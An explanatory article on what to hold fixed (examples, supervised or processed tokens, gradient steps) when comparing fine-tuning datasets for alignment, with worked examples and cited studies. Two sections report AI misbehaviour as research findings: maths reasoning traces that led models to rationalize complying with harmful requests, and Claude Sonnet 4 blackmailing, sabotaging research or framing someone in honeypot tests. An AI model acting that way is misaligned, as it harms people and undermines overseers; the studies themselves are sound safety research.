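# What to Hold Fixed When Comparing Datasets for Alignment Training

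## What a comparison of training datasets measures

A data ablation is an experiment that measures how training data affects a model. A researcher trains identical copies of one model on different datasets, keeps the rest of the training run as constant as possible, and gives every copy the same tests. Each training run is called an arm of the experiment. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, use these experiments to find out which data produces a behaviour they want, such as honesty or the refusal of dangerous requests.

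The usual rule for ablations is to change one variable at a time. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) explains that if several things change and performance improves, nobody knows which change caused it. The rule is harder to follow for a dataset than for a single software setting, because replacing a dataset usually changes the number of examples, their length and the total amount of text, and therefore the number of updates the model receives. A researcher can make some of these quantities equal across training runs, but not all of them.

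### How supervised fine-tuning works

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a model that has already learned to predict text and trains it to reproduce the assistant's side of example conversations. Each training item, called an example or sequence, is usually a whole conversation or an agentic transcript. An agentic transcript records a model working through a task over many turns, including its tool calls (such as running a command or searching the web) and their outputs.

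Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in an example the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the loss measures how badly it predicted the token that did come next. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the documentation of a widely used training program, gives the loss on a sequence of T tokens as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

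where θ stands for the model's weights, y_t for the token at position t, and y_{<t} for everything before it. A correct token to which the model gave a probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss. A probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. From the loss the software computes a gradient, the direction in which to move each weight so that the loss falls. The learning rate sets how far the weights move.

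The software works through a batch of examples, averages the loss over them, and then updates the weights once. It can average per token or per sequence, which affects how much a long example counts. Each update is a gradient step, and one full pass through the dataset is an epoch. If a large batch doesn't fit in a graphics processor's memory, the software splits it into micro-batches, adds up their gradients, and updates the weights after the last one. In an example from Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation*, four micro-batches of 8 examples make an effective batch of 32. In a real run reported in *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning methods, each device accumulated gradients over 16 micro-batches of one example, for an effective batch of 128 across the devices. An epoch of 61,184 examples therefore took 478 gradient steps.

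Packing also affects these counts. Examples differ in length, so software that handles a batch as a rectangular block pads the short ones, which wastes computation. Packing avoids most of this padding by joining several examples into one long training sequence. Hugging Face found that packing made training three to five times faster but also put up to 33 times as many tokens into each gradient step. An epoch at the same nominal batch size therefore contains far fewer updates, and in a comparison at a batch size of 128, the packed run scored markedly lower on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Turning packing on to save time may therefore also change the result of an ablation.

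### Two datasets with the same number of tokens

Suppose dataset A consists of 8,000 chats and dataset B of 800 agentic transcripts. Each chat has 400 supervised tokens (tokens that enter the loss, usually only those the assistant wrote), and each transcript has 4,000. Both datasets then have 3.2 million supervised tokens, so a researcher might reasonably call them the same size.

With batches of 80 examples, however, one epoch takes 100 gradient steps on A and 10 on B. Each batch from B contains ten times as much text, but the model gets a tenth as many updates. If the researcher instead fills each batch with 32,000 supervised tokens (80 chats or 8 transcripts), both datasets take 100 steps. Training frameworks offer both ways of building a batch. The documentation for one framework, VeOmni's *Usage of dyn_bsz*, recommends a token budget per batch for pretraining and a fixed number of examples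 per batch for SFT, on the grounds that people doing SFT care more about how many epochs they complete. Following that advice for SFT on A and B produces the tenfold difference in steps.

Cutting A to 800 chats gives both datasets the same number of examples, but leaves A with 320,000 supervised tokens, a tenth as many as B. The table lists the possibilities.

| Arm | Distinct examples | Epochs | Supervised tokens seen | Supervised tokens per step | Gradient steps |
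|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 80 chats per batch | 8,000 | 1 | 3.2 million | 32,000 | 100 |
| B, 80 transcripts per batch | 800 | 1 | 3.2 million | 320,000 | 10 |
| B, 8 transcripts per batch | 800 | 1 | 3.2 million | 32,000 | 100 |
| A cut to 800 chats, 80 per batch | 800 | 1 | 320,000 | 32,000 | 10 |
| A cut to 800 chats and repeated, 80 per batch | 800 | 10 | 3.2 million | 32,000 | 100 |

No choice of settings removes every difference, because two identities tie the quantities together:

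$$\text{tokens seen} = \text{examples} \times \text{mean length} \times \text{epochs}$$

$$\text{gradient steps} = \frac{\text{examples} \times \text{epochs}}{\text{examples per batch}}$$

The mean length is ten times greater in B. Equal examples and equal epochs therefore give B ten times the tokens, whatever the batch size. Equal tokens and equal epochs require ten times as many examples in A. The only way to equalise examples and tokens together is to repeat the shortened A ten times, and then the model has seen every chat ten times and every transcript once. Steps are easier to equalise, since the batch size is free, but the adjustment puts the difference somewhere else: B reaches 100 steps only with 8 examples in a batch where A has 80. (Cutting every transcript to its first 400 supervised tokens would make all the numbers agree, at the price of the later turns that made B worth testing.)

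Repeating data during training can itself affect the comparison. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that after about two epochs their models began to overfit and became worse at following general instructions.

Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) made this trade in *PRIOR*, which tested whether a model learns tool use better from transcripts with more reasoning before each tool call. From 2,000 transcripts, some of them direct answers without tools, they selected 320, mostly by the average length of that reasoning. The selection made up 16% of the examples but held about 25% of the supervised tokens, so they trained on it for four epochs and on the full set for one. This made supervised tokens approximately equal and gave both arms 50 updates. After an identical round of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks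 and receives a reward for correct answers, the selection arm scored 69.75% across five benchmarks and the full-set arm 66.24%. The arms still differed in epochs and in the number of distinct examples, so the lead might have come from repetition. To check, the researchers also trained for four epochs on 320 randomly drawn transcripts with the same token total as the selection, and that arm scored 66.67%. Repeating a smaller set therefore explained little of the gain, most of which came from the choice of transcripts.

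### What a researcher may want to know

"Which dataset is better?" can mean at least four different questions, and the answer can depend on which one the researcher has in mind. Suppose a model trained on all of B behaves better than one trained on 800 of A's chats, but worse than one trained on all 8,000. B's transcripts would then be better than A's chats per example but worse per token.

If examples are the scarce resource, for instance because experts have to write or check each one, the comparison should use the same number from each dataset and let the token counts differ, since the extra text in a longer example is part of what the expert's work produced. *Model-Aware Data Selection from In-and-Out Information Interplay* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares methods of choosing training data in this way. Each method picked between 1,000 and 8,000 examples from the same pool of 80,000,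 and the data order, random seed and training settings stayed the same. Comparing methods at the same number of examples shows which one picks the better set, but not whether it did well partly by picking longer examples. Comparisons between different numbers of examples are harder to interpret because every run lasted one epoch. With a fixed batch size, 8,000 examples bring eight times as many updates as 1,000, so a higher score with more examples reflects more training as well as more data.

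A separate comparison, with token counts held equal, measures the value of data per token. This is useful when a developer pays another model by the token to generate the data, or when a critic suspects that a dataset gives better results only because it is bigger. *DataEvolver* (2026), which presents an automatic system for preparing training data, matched the number of examples in its main experiments and then added a check with 1.5 million tokens in each arm. The prepared data still scored higher, by 98.4 to 86.5 on an easier set of science questions and by 92.2 to 89.0 on a harder one, so its advantage in that check did not depend on having more text.

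Datasets matched on tokens can still differ in many other ways. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one model on each of five collections of agentic transcripts, using 88.48 million supervised tokens and three random seeds for each. The model scored 53.56% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, after training on their own collection, and between 47.19% and 49.44% after training on the other four. But the collections came from different teacher models, and theirs contained repeats because they had sampled its 3,000 training entries with replacement from only 1,422 distinct transcripts. To control for the teacher, they collected new transcripts of conventional terminal tasks with the teacher model behind their own collection. Training on the same number of tokens from these transcripts gave a score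 of 49.06%, which makes it much more likely that the kind of task explains the gap. The number of gradient steps can also differ at equal tokens. *EmbGen* (2026), a work on synthetic training data, fixed budgets of 5 million and 20 million tokens with batches of 32 examples, so the number of steps varied between datasets, as it does for A and B in batches of 80.

*A Scaling Law for Token Efficiency in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Lagasse, Kierans and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it matters if a fixed number of tokens comes as many short examples or a few long ones. With about 11,560 tokens per arm, an average of 455 short examples gave an accuracy of 0.294 on a task of detecting biased text, and 171 longer ones gave 0.278. This is weak evidence because the gap is small, the models had at most a billion parameters, and even the "long" examples averaged only 68 tokens. Short and long examples also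 differ in content, and *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) makes the general point that datasets with equal token counts can differ substantially in diversity, redundancy and quality.

Someone with a fixed number of hours on a cluster will care about what the data achieves per unit of compute, so the right quantity to hold fixed is the compute each arm uses. The number of supervised tokens can be a very poor guide to that compute when the data includes transcripts.

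A developer choosing data for a real product may care about none of these rates. The developer will train on whichever dataset gives the best model, and will tune the training settings to suit it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, argue that this should be the normal standard for judging data. In their notation the best dataset is

$$D_{i^*} = \arg\min_{i} \; \min_{\lambda \in \Lambda} \; \ell_{\text{val}}\big(\theta(D_i; \lambda)\big)$$

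where λ is a choice of settings within a feasible range Λ, θ(D_i; λ) is the model that results from training on dataset D_i with those settings, and ℓ_val is its loss on validation data. The inner minimum means that each dataset gets its own best settings before any comparison takes place. Identical settings, the usual guarantee of fairness, can favour one dataset by accident. When Wang and colleagues trained a small model on two versions of the same web corpus, a slight increase in the learning rate reversed which version came out ahead.

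That experiment concerned pretraining, the much longer stage before SFT. O'Neill and colleagues provide related but milder evidence for SFT. They trained on 5,000 examples from each of four datasets for one epoch, although the supervised tokens per example differed by a factor of 18 to 23. When they trained all the weights, the best learning rate was about 2.6 times higher for ten times as many tokens. With LoRA, a cheaper method that trains only a small set of added weights, the factor was about 1.5, small enough that one default learning rate worked for all four datasets. Four datasets are few for estimating such a trend. Still, a comparison of A and B as finished datasets should let each have its own learning rate, batch size and number of epochs, and should not try to equalise the steps.

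### Supervised and processed tokens

So far, "tokens" has meant supervised tokens. The model also processes prompts, files and tool outputs, which are normally excluded from the loss. The total number of processed tokens, supervised or not, largely determines how much compute training takes. This total is close to the number of supervised tokens in a chat with a short question, but the two can be far apart in an agentic transcript because a one-line command may return pages of output.

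*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, explains that developers leave tool outputs out of the loss because a model that learns to predict search results, for example, may start to invent them instead of running the search. The share of tokens that remains in the loss varies considerably between datasets. *OriGent* (2026) gives figures for a collection of hardware-engineering transcripts, *TrajLong* (2026) for coding and search transcripts, and *SoFT* (2026) for a smaller mixture of agentic tasks.

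| Collection | Processed tokens | Supervised tokens | Supervised share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OriGent* | 1.07 billion | 256.3 million | 24% |
| *TrajLong*, code | 10.50 billion | 2.36 billion | 22.5% |
| *TrajLong*, search | 10.48 billion | 1.03 billion | 9.8% |
| *SoFT* | 53.6 million | 7.3 million | 14% |

Supervised tokens are not always the same as the tokens the assistant wrote. *OriGent* excluded nearly 40,000 assistant turns, almost all because they contained no reasoning.

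These shares change the comparison of A and B. If each chat in A opens with a 100-token question, the model processes 4 million tokens in one epoch of A. In one epoch of B, it processes about 14 million tokens if B has the supervised share of *TrajLong*'s coding transcripts, and about 33 million if B has the share of the search transcripts. The datasets have equal numbers of supervised tokens, yet the model processes between three and a half and eight times as many tokens for B. A researcher who matched processed tokens at 4 million could use only about 225 of B's 800 transcripts in the coding case, and fewer than 100 in the search case. Batches with a token budget raise the same problem, since the budget in VeOmni applies to total sequence length. At 32,000 processed tokens, a batch would hold 64 of the chats but only one whole transcript from the coding case.

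It is also not settled that tool outputs should stay out of the loss. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) trained models on 50,000 terminal transcripts in which tool outputs made up about 45% of the tokens. One arm had the usual loss on the assistant's tokens alone, and another had a loss on the tool outputs as well. After SFT, models with 4 billion parameters solved 4.5% and 4.4% of Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks on a single attempt, so training on the outputs did no visible damage. After reinforcement learning, the arm with the additional loss led by 7.2% to 5.6%, but at 8 billion parameters it trailed on single attempts and led only when the model had several tries. The two arms had the same examples, processed tokens, gradient steps and epochs, but the arm with the additional loss had at least 1.8 times as many supervised tokens.

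A paper that reports training on "equal tokens" may mean all the tokens processed or only the supervised ones. The token counter in Hugging Face's program records all the tokens processed, while the loss printed beside it is an average over only the supervised tokens. Li and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by stating their budget in "assistant-loss tokens".

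## Matching the number of examples or conversations

Matching two datasets on the number of examples, and letting their token counts differ, suits data that people write by hand. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned a language model on exactly 1,000 examples, 200 of which they wrote themselves. They call the work laborious. A rival team with the same budget might also manage about 200, so it is fair to compare 200 with 200. (It stops being fair if the rival's answers take three times as long to write. Hours of work would then be a better thing to match.)

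Matching the number of examples is also right when each example covers a distinct situation. LIMA's training set included 13 toxic or malicious prompts, with answers that refuse in part or in full and explain why. After training, the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. A researcher who wants to know whether better refusals would raise those figures should keep the number of requests at 13, because refusals twice as long would add tokens without covering any new kind of request.

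Two datasets with the same number of examples can cover very different situations, so the strictest match uses the same prompts in both and varies only the responses.

### What counts as one example

The number of examples depends on how a dataset stores its conversations. A conversation might have ten user messages of 100 tokens each and ten replies of 400 tokens each. A developer can store it as one example or split it into ten, with or without the earlier turns in each.

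| How the conversation is stored | Examples | Supervised tokens | Processed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole, with loss on every reply | 1 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Ten pieces with the earlier turns, loss on the last reply only | 10 | 4,000 | 27,500 |
| Ten pieces with the earlier turns, loss on every reply | 10 | 22,000 | 27,500 |
| Ten pieces without the earlier turns | 10 | 4,000 | 5,000 |

With a fixed batch size, each split version takes ten times as many gradient steps as the whole conversation. Keeping the earlier turns in each piece also multiplies the number of tokens processed by 5.5. If the software computes the loss on every reply in every piece, the model trains on the first reply ten times and on the last one only once. Readers can't determine any of this from a paper that reports only "1,000 examples per arm."

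For most comparisons of alignment data, the conversation is a better unit than the turn, because turns in the same conversation share a user and a topic and so are not independent situations. The turn may be better for agentic transcripts in which each turn poses a new decision, such as whether to delete a file. The choice of unit also affects how large a change to the data appears to be. Zhou and colleagues found that their model could hold a coherent conversation when trained without any dialogues, and that adding 30 hand-written dialogues greatly improved this ability. These made up about 3% of the conversations but a larger share of the turns.

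Repeated material makes counting even harder. A dataset can include the same transcript more than once, as Li and colleagues' dataset did, and a preference dataset can contain several pairs of answers to one prompt.

### One thousand examples against 52,000

Zhou and colleagues built LIMA to test their hypothesis that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that alignment mostly teaches it the style and format in which to answer users. If so, a small set of good examples should be enough. They made LIMA by training LLaMA, a Meta model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples. They trained another copy of LLaMA on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 examples that an earlier team had generated with an OpenAI model. Crowd workers compared the two models' answers to 300 prompts and tended to prefer LIMA's.

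Alpaca had 52 times as many examples as LIMA, but the difference in tokens was smaller. LIMA's examples held about 750,000 tokens, and its answers averaged almost 700. *Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) reports that LIMA's answers were more than twice as long as even the 1,000 longest in Alpaca. Alpaca's answers therefore contained less than 26 times as much text in total. LIMA still did better with far less data, but the ratio people usually quote exaggerates how much less.

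Answer lengths also varied within LIMA. Answers averaged 1,811 tokens in the 200 examples from the how-to website wikiHow and 334 in the 200 that the researchers wrote. The wikiHow examples were a fifth of the dataset but held slightly more than half of its answer tokens, at least before the software trimmed texts to 2,048 tokens.

Zhou and colleagues matched the number of examples in two smaller experiments. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on 2,000 examples each and asked ChatGPT to grade the answers from 1 to 6. In one experiment, training on varied questions from the Stack Exchange forums gave significantly better results than training on wikiHow's more uniform how-to questions. They acknowledge that the two sources may differ in other ways. Extra text probably doesn't explain the result, though, because wikiHow's answers were longer, and in the main dataset they were more than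 three times as long.

In the other experiment, filtering the Stack Exchange data raised the average grade by half a point. Zhou and colleagues treat this as an effect of quality, but their filter also removed answers shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, so the experiment can't separate the effect of quality from that of length.

Other researchers tried to find good examples automatically. AlpaGasus, as Zhao and colleagues describe it, used OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo to score every Alpaca example from 1 to 5 and kept the roughly 9,000 that scored at least 4.5. Zhao and colleagues used a much simpler method, selecting the 1,000 examples with the longest responses. They compared this selection with LIMA and the 1,000 examples that GPT-3.5-Turbo had scored highest. They trained a copy of Meta's Llama-2-7B on each set for 15 epochs, with the same batch size and learning rate. The three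 training runs therefore had the same number of examples, epochs and gradient steps, but different numbers of tokens.

GPT-4 judged the models' answers to 1,030 new instructions. The model trained on the longest responses won 46.3% of its comparisons with the model trained on LIMA, lost 28.3%, and tied the rest. It also beat the model trained on the highest-scored examples. The two selections from Alpaca barely overlapped, since most of the longest examples had scored only 3.5.

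Longer examples contain more supervised tokens, so they may have beaten the highest-scored examples only because they gave the model more text to learn from. That can't explain why they also beat LIMA, which had more than twice as many answer tokens. Zhao and colleagues also conclude from this comparison that length alone does not make a training set good.

The 1,000 longest examples also did better than all of Alpaca, but this result is harder to interpret because little was held fixed. Training on the full dataset ran for 3 epochs at twice the learning rate used for the small sets, and the software cut its texts at 512 tokens instead of 2,048.

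A similar problem affects another result in favour of small datasets. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2024) found that a model trained on 1,000 examples gave more factual and more useful answers than models trained on 52 and 326 times as many. But the 1,000-example model was trained with LoRA, while the others had all their weights trained. The paper's comparison between LoRA models is better evidence about the number of examples. Among those models, using 52 or 326 times as much data made no significant difference to any of five ratings, even though it meant far more gradient steps, since every run lasted three epochs.

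### Judges that prefer long answers

Models used as judges tend to favour longer answers. A model trained on long responses usually writes long ones, so it may win comparisons without giving better answers. This is a serious concern with a method that selects examples purely by length.

Zhao and colleagues replied that LIMA's training answers were more than twice as long as theirs, while the two models wrote answers of similar length during the test. The win over LIMA therefore could not come mainly from longer output. They also ran several checks against the other models:

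- They stopped the models trained on all of Alpaca and on its highest-scored examples from ending an answer before 150 tokens. GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 still preferred the model trained on the longest responses. This check is fairly weak, because a model forced to continue after it would have stopped may write padding.
- With a different base model, Mistral-7B, they used prompts to bring the lengths together. In one comparison the answers averaged 184 tokens for the longest-response model and 197 for the model trained on all of Alpaca, and the judges again preferred the former.
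- They collected 425 human preferences, with instructions to ignore length, and the longest-response model won 71.0% of them. The opponent was again the model trained on all of Alpaca, so this says nothing about LIMA.

The checks make it unlikely that judges' preference for longer answers explains the whole result, but they do not show that the method's advantage over LIMA is robust. The win rates below are from AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which a judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4-Turbo. The average lengths also come from the benchmark.

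| Base model | Training set | Win rate | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1,000 longest | 3.16% | 1,810 |
| Llama-2-7B | LIMA | 2.74% | 1,360 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,000 highest-scored | 2.69% | 745 |
| Mistral-7B | 1,000 longest | 7.13% | 937 |
| Mistral-7B | LIMA | 6.76% | 1,197 |
| Mistral-7B | 1,000 highest-scored | 4.91% | 502 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1,000 longest | 4.80% | 1,104 |
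| Llama-2-13B | LIMA | 5.64% | 1,097 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1,000 highest-scored | 4.87% | 540 |

On Llama-2-7B, the longest-response model led LIMA by 0.42 points, or about three instructions out of 805. Its answers were a third longer than LIMA's, so the similarity in length did not hold on this benchmark. On Mistral-7B, the longest-response model led with shorter answers, which supports Zhao and colleagues. On Llama-2-13B, the two models' answers were equally long and LIMA won. The model trained on the highest-scored examples also scored slightly above the longest-response model there, with answers half as long.

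Multiple-choice tests don't need a judge. On a set of them, training on LIMA raised Llama-2-7B's average score from 53.1% to 55.9%, while training on the 1,000 longest examples raised it by only about one point. These tests measure knowledge and reasoning more than conversation quality, so the results don't contradict GPT-4's verdict, but they are a reason not to call either dataset better in general.

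Newer evaluations adjust for length directly. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (Han and Huang, 2026) compares five methods of choosing 10% of a dataset, including its own. When Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on selections from WizardLM, a set of 70,000 instructions, the judge GPT-4.1-mini preferred every selection to the full dataset. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the selection made by the paper's own method scored 6.11% and the full dataset 6.02%. After the benchmark's adjustment for answer length, the full dataset scored 14.75%, ahead of that selection at 13.13% and the other four. On another dataset, Alpaca-GPT4, the paper's method kept its lead over the full dataset after the adjustment. A preference for long answers can therefore determine whether a tenth of the data appears better than all of it, though it doesn't always.

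Rewarding length may also encourage models to invent details, which matters for alignment. Ghosh and colleagues show examples in which a fine-tuned model starts with a correct answer and then adds invented details. They suspect that the model imitates the long, thorough answers in its training data even when it lacks the knowledge to fill them. To check this, they trained another model on the same dataset with simplified responses. In their examples, it answered briefly and was less prone to invention. Both models were trained on the same prompts, so the difference came from the responses. A judge that prefers detail and does not check the facts might well have preferred the model that invented more.

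### Random samples of the same size

When a selected part of a dataset does better than the whole, a random part might do just as well if much of the data is redundant or poor. To test whether the selection method made the difference, researchers can train another model on a random sample of the same size as the selected part, or preferably train several on different samples.

Zhao and colleagues compared training on the 1,000 longest Alpaca examples with training on 1,000 random ones and on the 1,000 shortest. Relative to its starting value, the loss fell most slowly on the longest examples. They interpret this to mean that long responses are harder to fit and so give the model more to learn. The model trained on the longest examples also received better ratings from PaLM-2 and scored higher on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions. Choosing the longest examples was therefore better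 than choosing at random, at least for this dataset and model.

The random sample had the same number of examples but much less text, because a typical Alpaca response is shorter than the longest thousand. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the long examples were better or the model benefited from more tokens. Hu and colleagues avoided this problem in their work on tool use by drawing random transcripts with the same token total as their selection. A researcher who suspects that a method mainly picks long examples needs a random sample matched on tokens in this way.

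Random samples are missing from the main comparisons of Han and Huang, which set their method against four rivals and the full dataset. Their method estimates how much each example helps a model with related tasks when it appears in the prompt as a demonstration. In head-to-head tests with Llama-3.1-8B and the Alpaca-GPT4 data, they computed a score of

$$\frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{number of prompts}} + 1$$

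against the model trained on everything, so that 1 means a draw. Their selection scored 1.215, and the rivals between 1.076 and 1.198. Han and Huang conclude that the original data contains a lot of redundancy and noise. That may be right, but if it is, a random tenth might also score above 1, and nobody can tell from these figures how much of the 0.215 belongs to the method. The differences between the five methods are more informative, since all of them chose the same number of examples, although they may have chosen different amounts of text.

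With the WizardLM data, all five selections did worse than the full dataset on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Llama-3.1-8B solved 52.84% of the problems when trained on the best selection, against 55.42% when trained on the full dataset. A test based only on judges' preferences would not have shown this loss.

### Maths examples with and without reasoning traces

Equal numbers of examples can also leave the cause of a safety problem unclear. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained models on maths problems with solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B. Each solution began with a reasoning trace, in which the larger model tried approaches, checked its work and sometimes backtracked, and ended with a step-by-step answer. For a second arm, Ren and colleagues deleted the traces and kept the step-by-step answers. Both arms used the same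 20,480 problems and ran for 8 epochs and 640 gradient steps.

They then gave each model 300 harmful instructions from the HEx-PHI benchmark. GPT-4.1 scored the replies from 1 to 5, and a 5, meaning full compliance, counted as a successful attack. GPT-4.1 saw only the final reply, so harmful material in the reasoning did not count. Ren and colleagues also searched the models' output for self-rationalization, in which a model produces a justification for helping, such as that a request is "for educational purposes". The results for Qwen3-14B-Base were as follows.

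| Training data | Successful attacks | Replies with self-rationalization | Score on MATH500 (maths problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 20.0% | 6.3% | 77.8% |
| Maths without traces | 23.3% | 31.0% | 82.4% |
| Maths with traces | 53.7% | 67.3% | 95.1% |

Training on the maths data raised the rate of successful attacks by about 3 points without traces and by about 34 points with them. Two other base models showed the same pattern. Nothing in the training data concerned harmful requests, so the increase was a side effect. The traces caused the larger increase, because they were the only difference between the arms.

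But a trace also adds many tokens. Ren and colleagues do not give the average length of their training examples, but the models' outputs allow a rough guess. On MATH500, the model trained with traces generated about 5,300 tokens per problem, and the model trained without them generated about 815. If the training data differed by a similar factor, the model trained with traces was trained on more than six times as many supervised tokens. That difference alone may have moved its weights further from the base model and weakened its tendency to refuse.

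Ren and colleagues attribute the damage to what they call the procedural patterns in the traces. In their view, a model that learns to persist, look for alternatives and work around obstacles may come to treat its own refusal as one more obstacle. Their main evidence is that the rates of self-rationalization and successful attacks rose together across the checkpoints saved during training with traces, with a correlation of 0.979. The explanation is plausible, but both rates could also have risen simply because the model had trained on more text, and Ren and colleagues call the correlations descriptive. Self-rationalization also rose from 6.3% to 31.0% in the arm without traces, where successful attacks hardly increased, so it can't be sufficient by itself to make attacks succeed. The detector works by matching phrases and may produce false positives.

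There is some indirect evidence that the number of tokens alone does not explain the higher attack rate with traces. That rate averaged 44.8% over the saved checkpoints, not far below the final 53.7%, which suggests that much of the damage came well before the end of training, when the model had seen only part of its tokens. Without traces, the rate averaged 24.7% and finished at 23.3%, with no sign of a steady rise as tokens accumulated. Still, Ren and colleagues report no comparison at equal token counts, and no arm that separates the content of the traces from their length.

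Such an arm could use the same problems and final answers but replace each trace with an equally long text that contains no trial and error, such as a very detailed explanation of the solution. Examples, steps and tokens would then all match. Training on six times as many problems without traces would also equalise the tokens, but it would change either the number of gradient steps or the size of each batch. Ren and colleagues also trained models on about 20,000 long traces from Countdown, a simple arithmetic game. These models became better at maths and science questions, but the published results include no safety test for them. If they were equally unsafe, the mathematical content of the traces would be very unlikely to be the cause, though the length of the traces could still be.

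The existing comparison is the right one for a developer who has these 20,000 examples and must decide whether to keep the traces. Keeping them makes the model much better at maths and much worse at refusals, whatever the mechanism. A developer who hopes to repair the refusals by shortening the traces needs results from the missing arm first, because shorter traces would help much less if the harm comes from the habit of working around obstacles.

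## Matching the number of tokens

Two datasets match on tokens when they contain the same amount of text, measured in tokens. Matching rules out the explanation that one model did better only because it had more text to learn from. It is most useful when the examples differ greatly in length, as chats and agentic transcripts do.

A researcher first has to decide which tokens to count. Supervised tokens are usually the right choice for alignment data, and processed tokens for questions about compute. The count can cover one pass through the dataset or the whole training run. Training on a million tokens for three epochs gives the model as much text as training on three million tokens once, but only a third as much new text.

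Token counts also depend on the model, since each model family splits text differently. In *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained three models on the same 36,006 maths examples, which came to 8.6 million tokens for Llama-3.2-3B and 9.4 million for Qwen3.5-9B. A budget of 10 million tokens therefore holds about a tenth more text for Llama than for Qwen.

Datasets with equal token counts can still differ in their number of examples, and therefore in their number of gradient steps if batches hold a fixed number of examples. For instance, dataset A's 8,000 chats had as many supervised tokens as B's 800 transcripts. With the same number of examples per batch, A gets ten times as many steps. It also covers ten times as many situations if each example presents a distinct one, such as a new temptation to deceive. Either advantage might explain a win for A.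 B would have to win without them, which would be more impressive than winning on equal terms, unless A's extra steps made its model overfit.

### Training Claude on honeypots and on advice

The choice of unit matters a great deal in a comparison from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wanted to reduce misbehaviour that Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 had shown in honeypots, which are fictional scenarios where the model works as an agent, has a strong goal, and comes across an unethical way to achieve it. The three honeypots they used gave the model chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research and frame someone for a crime. On average, it took the misaligned action 22% of the time.

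The researchers first had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios very like the test, and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not take the misaligned action. These 30 million tokens reduced misalignment only to 15%. Selecting transcripts by their score from the reward model Anthropic used at the time worked even less well.

Next they generated the responses with an extra instruction in the system prompt, the text that sets up the assistant's role, and removed the instruction before training. The most effective instruction was to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. The assistant still resisted temptation in every transcript, but it more often reasoned about its ethical obligations. Training on these responses reduced misalignment to about 3%.

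Finally, they built a dataset that looked much less like the test. In these chats the user, rather than the assistant, faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. The assistant gives a careful answer in line with Anthropic's constitution, a document describing the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude.

| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond Claude Sonnet 4's own training | – | 22% |
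| Honeypot transcripts, temptation resisted | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypot transcripts with ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The second and third rows compare datasets with nearly equal numbers of tokens. One dataset left misalignment at 15% and the other at 3%. The amount of text can't explain this difference, which came from what the assistant wrote.

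Kutasov and colleagues describe the advice data as 28 times more efficient, based on the last two rows (85 million tokens divided by 3 million). This figure matches the datasets on the result, about 1% misalignment, rather than on tokens, and compares how many tokens each needed to reach it.

### How the factor of 28 depends on the unit

The ratio of examples is probably much smaller than 28. The first honeypot set averaged about 3,000 tokens per transcript, so 85 million tokens would be about 28,000 transcripts if the larger set had the same average. The text of *Teaching Claude Why* gives the size of the advice data in tokens but not in examples. It includes one randomly chosen advice transcript, which is roughly 850 words, or about 1,150 tokens, counting the system prompt, question and answer. At that length, 3 million tokens would be about 2,600 examples.

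The two ratios are related by

$$\frac{N_h}{N_a} = \frac{T_h}{T_a} \times \frac{\ell_a}{\ell_h}$$

where N is the number of examples, T the number of tokens and ℓ the mean length, with h for honeypots and a for advice. With these estimates, 28 × 1,150 / 3,000 is about 11. One transcript is a thin basis for an average, of course. If the typical advice chat had 800 tokens the ratio would be about 8, and if it had 1,600 it would be about 15.

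The researchers also don't say whether their counts cover whole transcripts or only supervised tokens. If they cover whole transcripts, the ratio of supervised tokens could be different again. In the published advice chat, the assistant's answer is about two thirds of the text. A honeypot transcript has to set out a scenario, often through a series of emails, so the assistant's share may well be lower. The last row of the table below is based on an assumed share of one third.

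| Quantity | Honeypots | Advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, as reported | 85 million | 3 million | 28 |
| Examples, estimated | 28,000 | 2,600 | 11 |
| Supervised tokens, if the honeypot share is one third | 28 million | 2 million | 14 |

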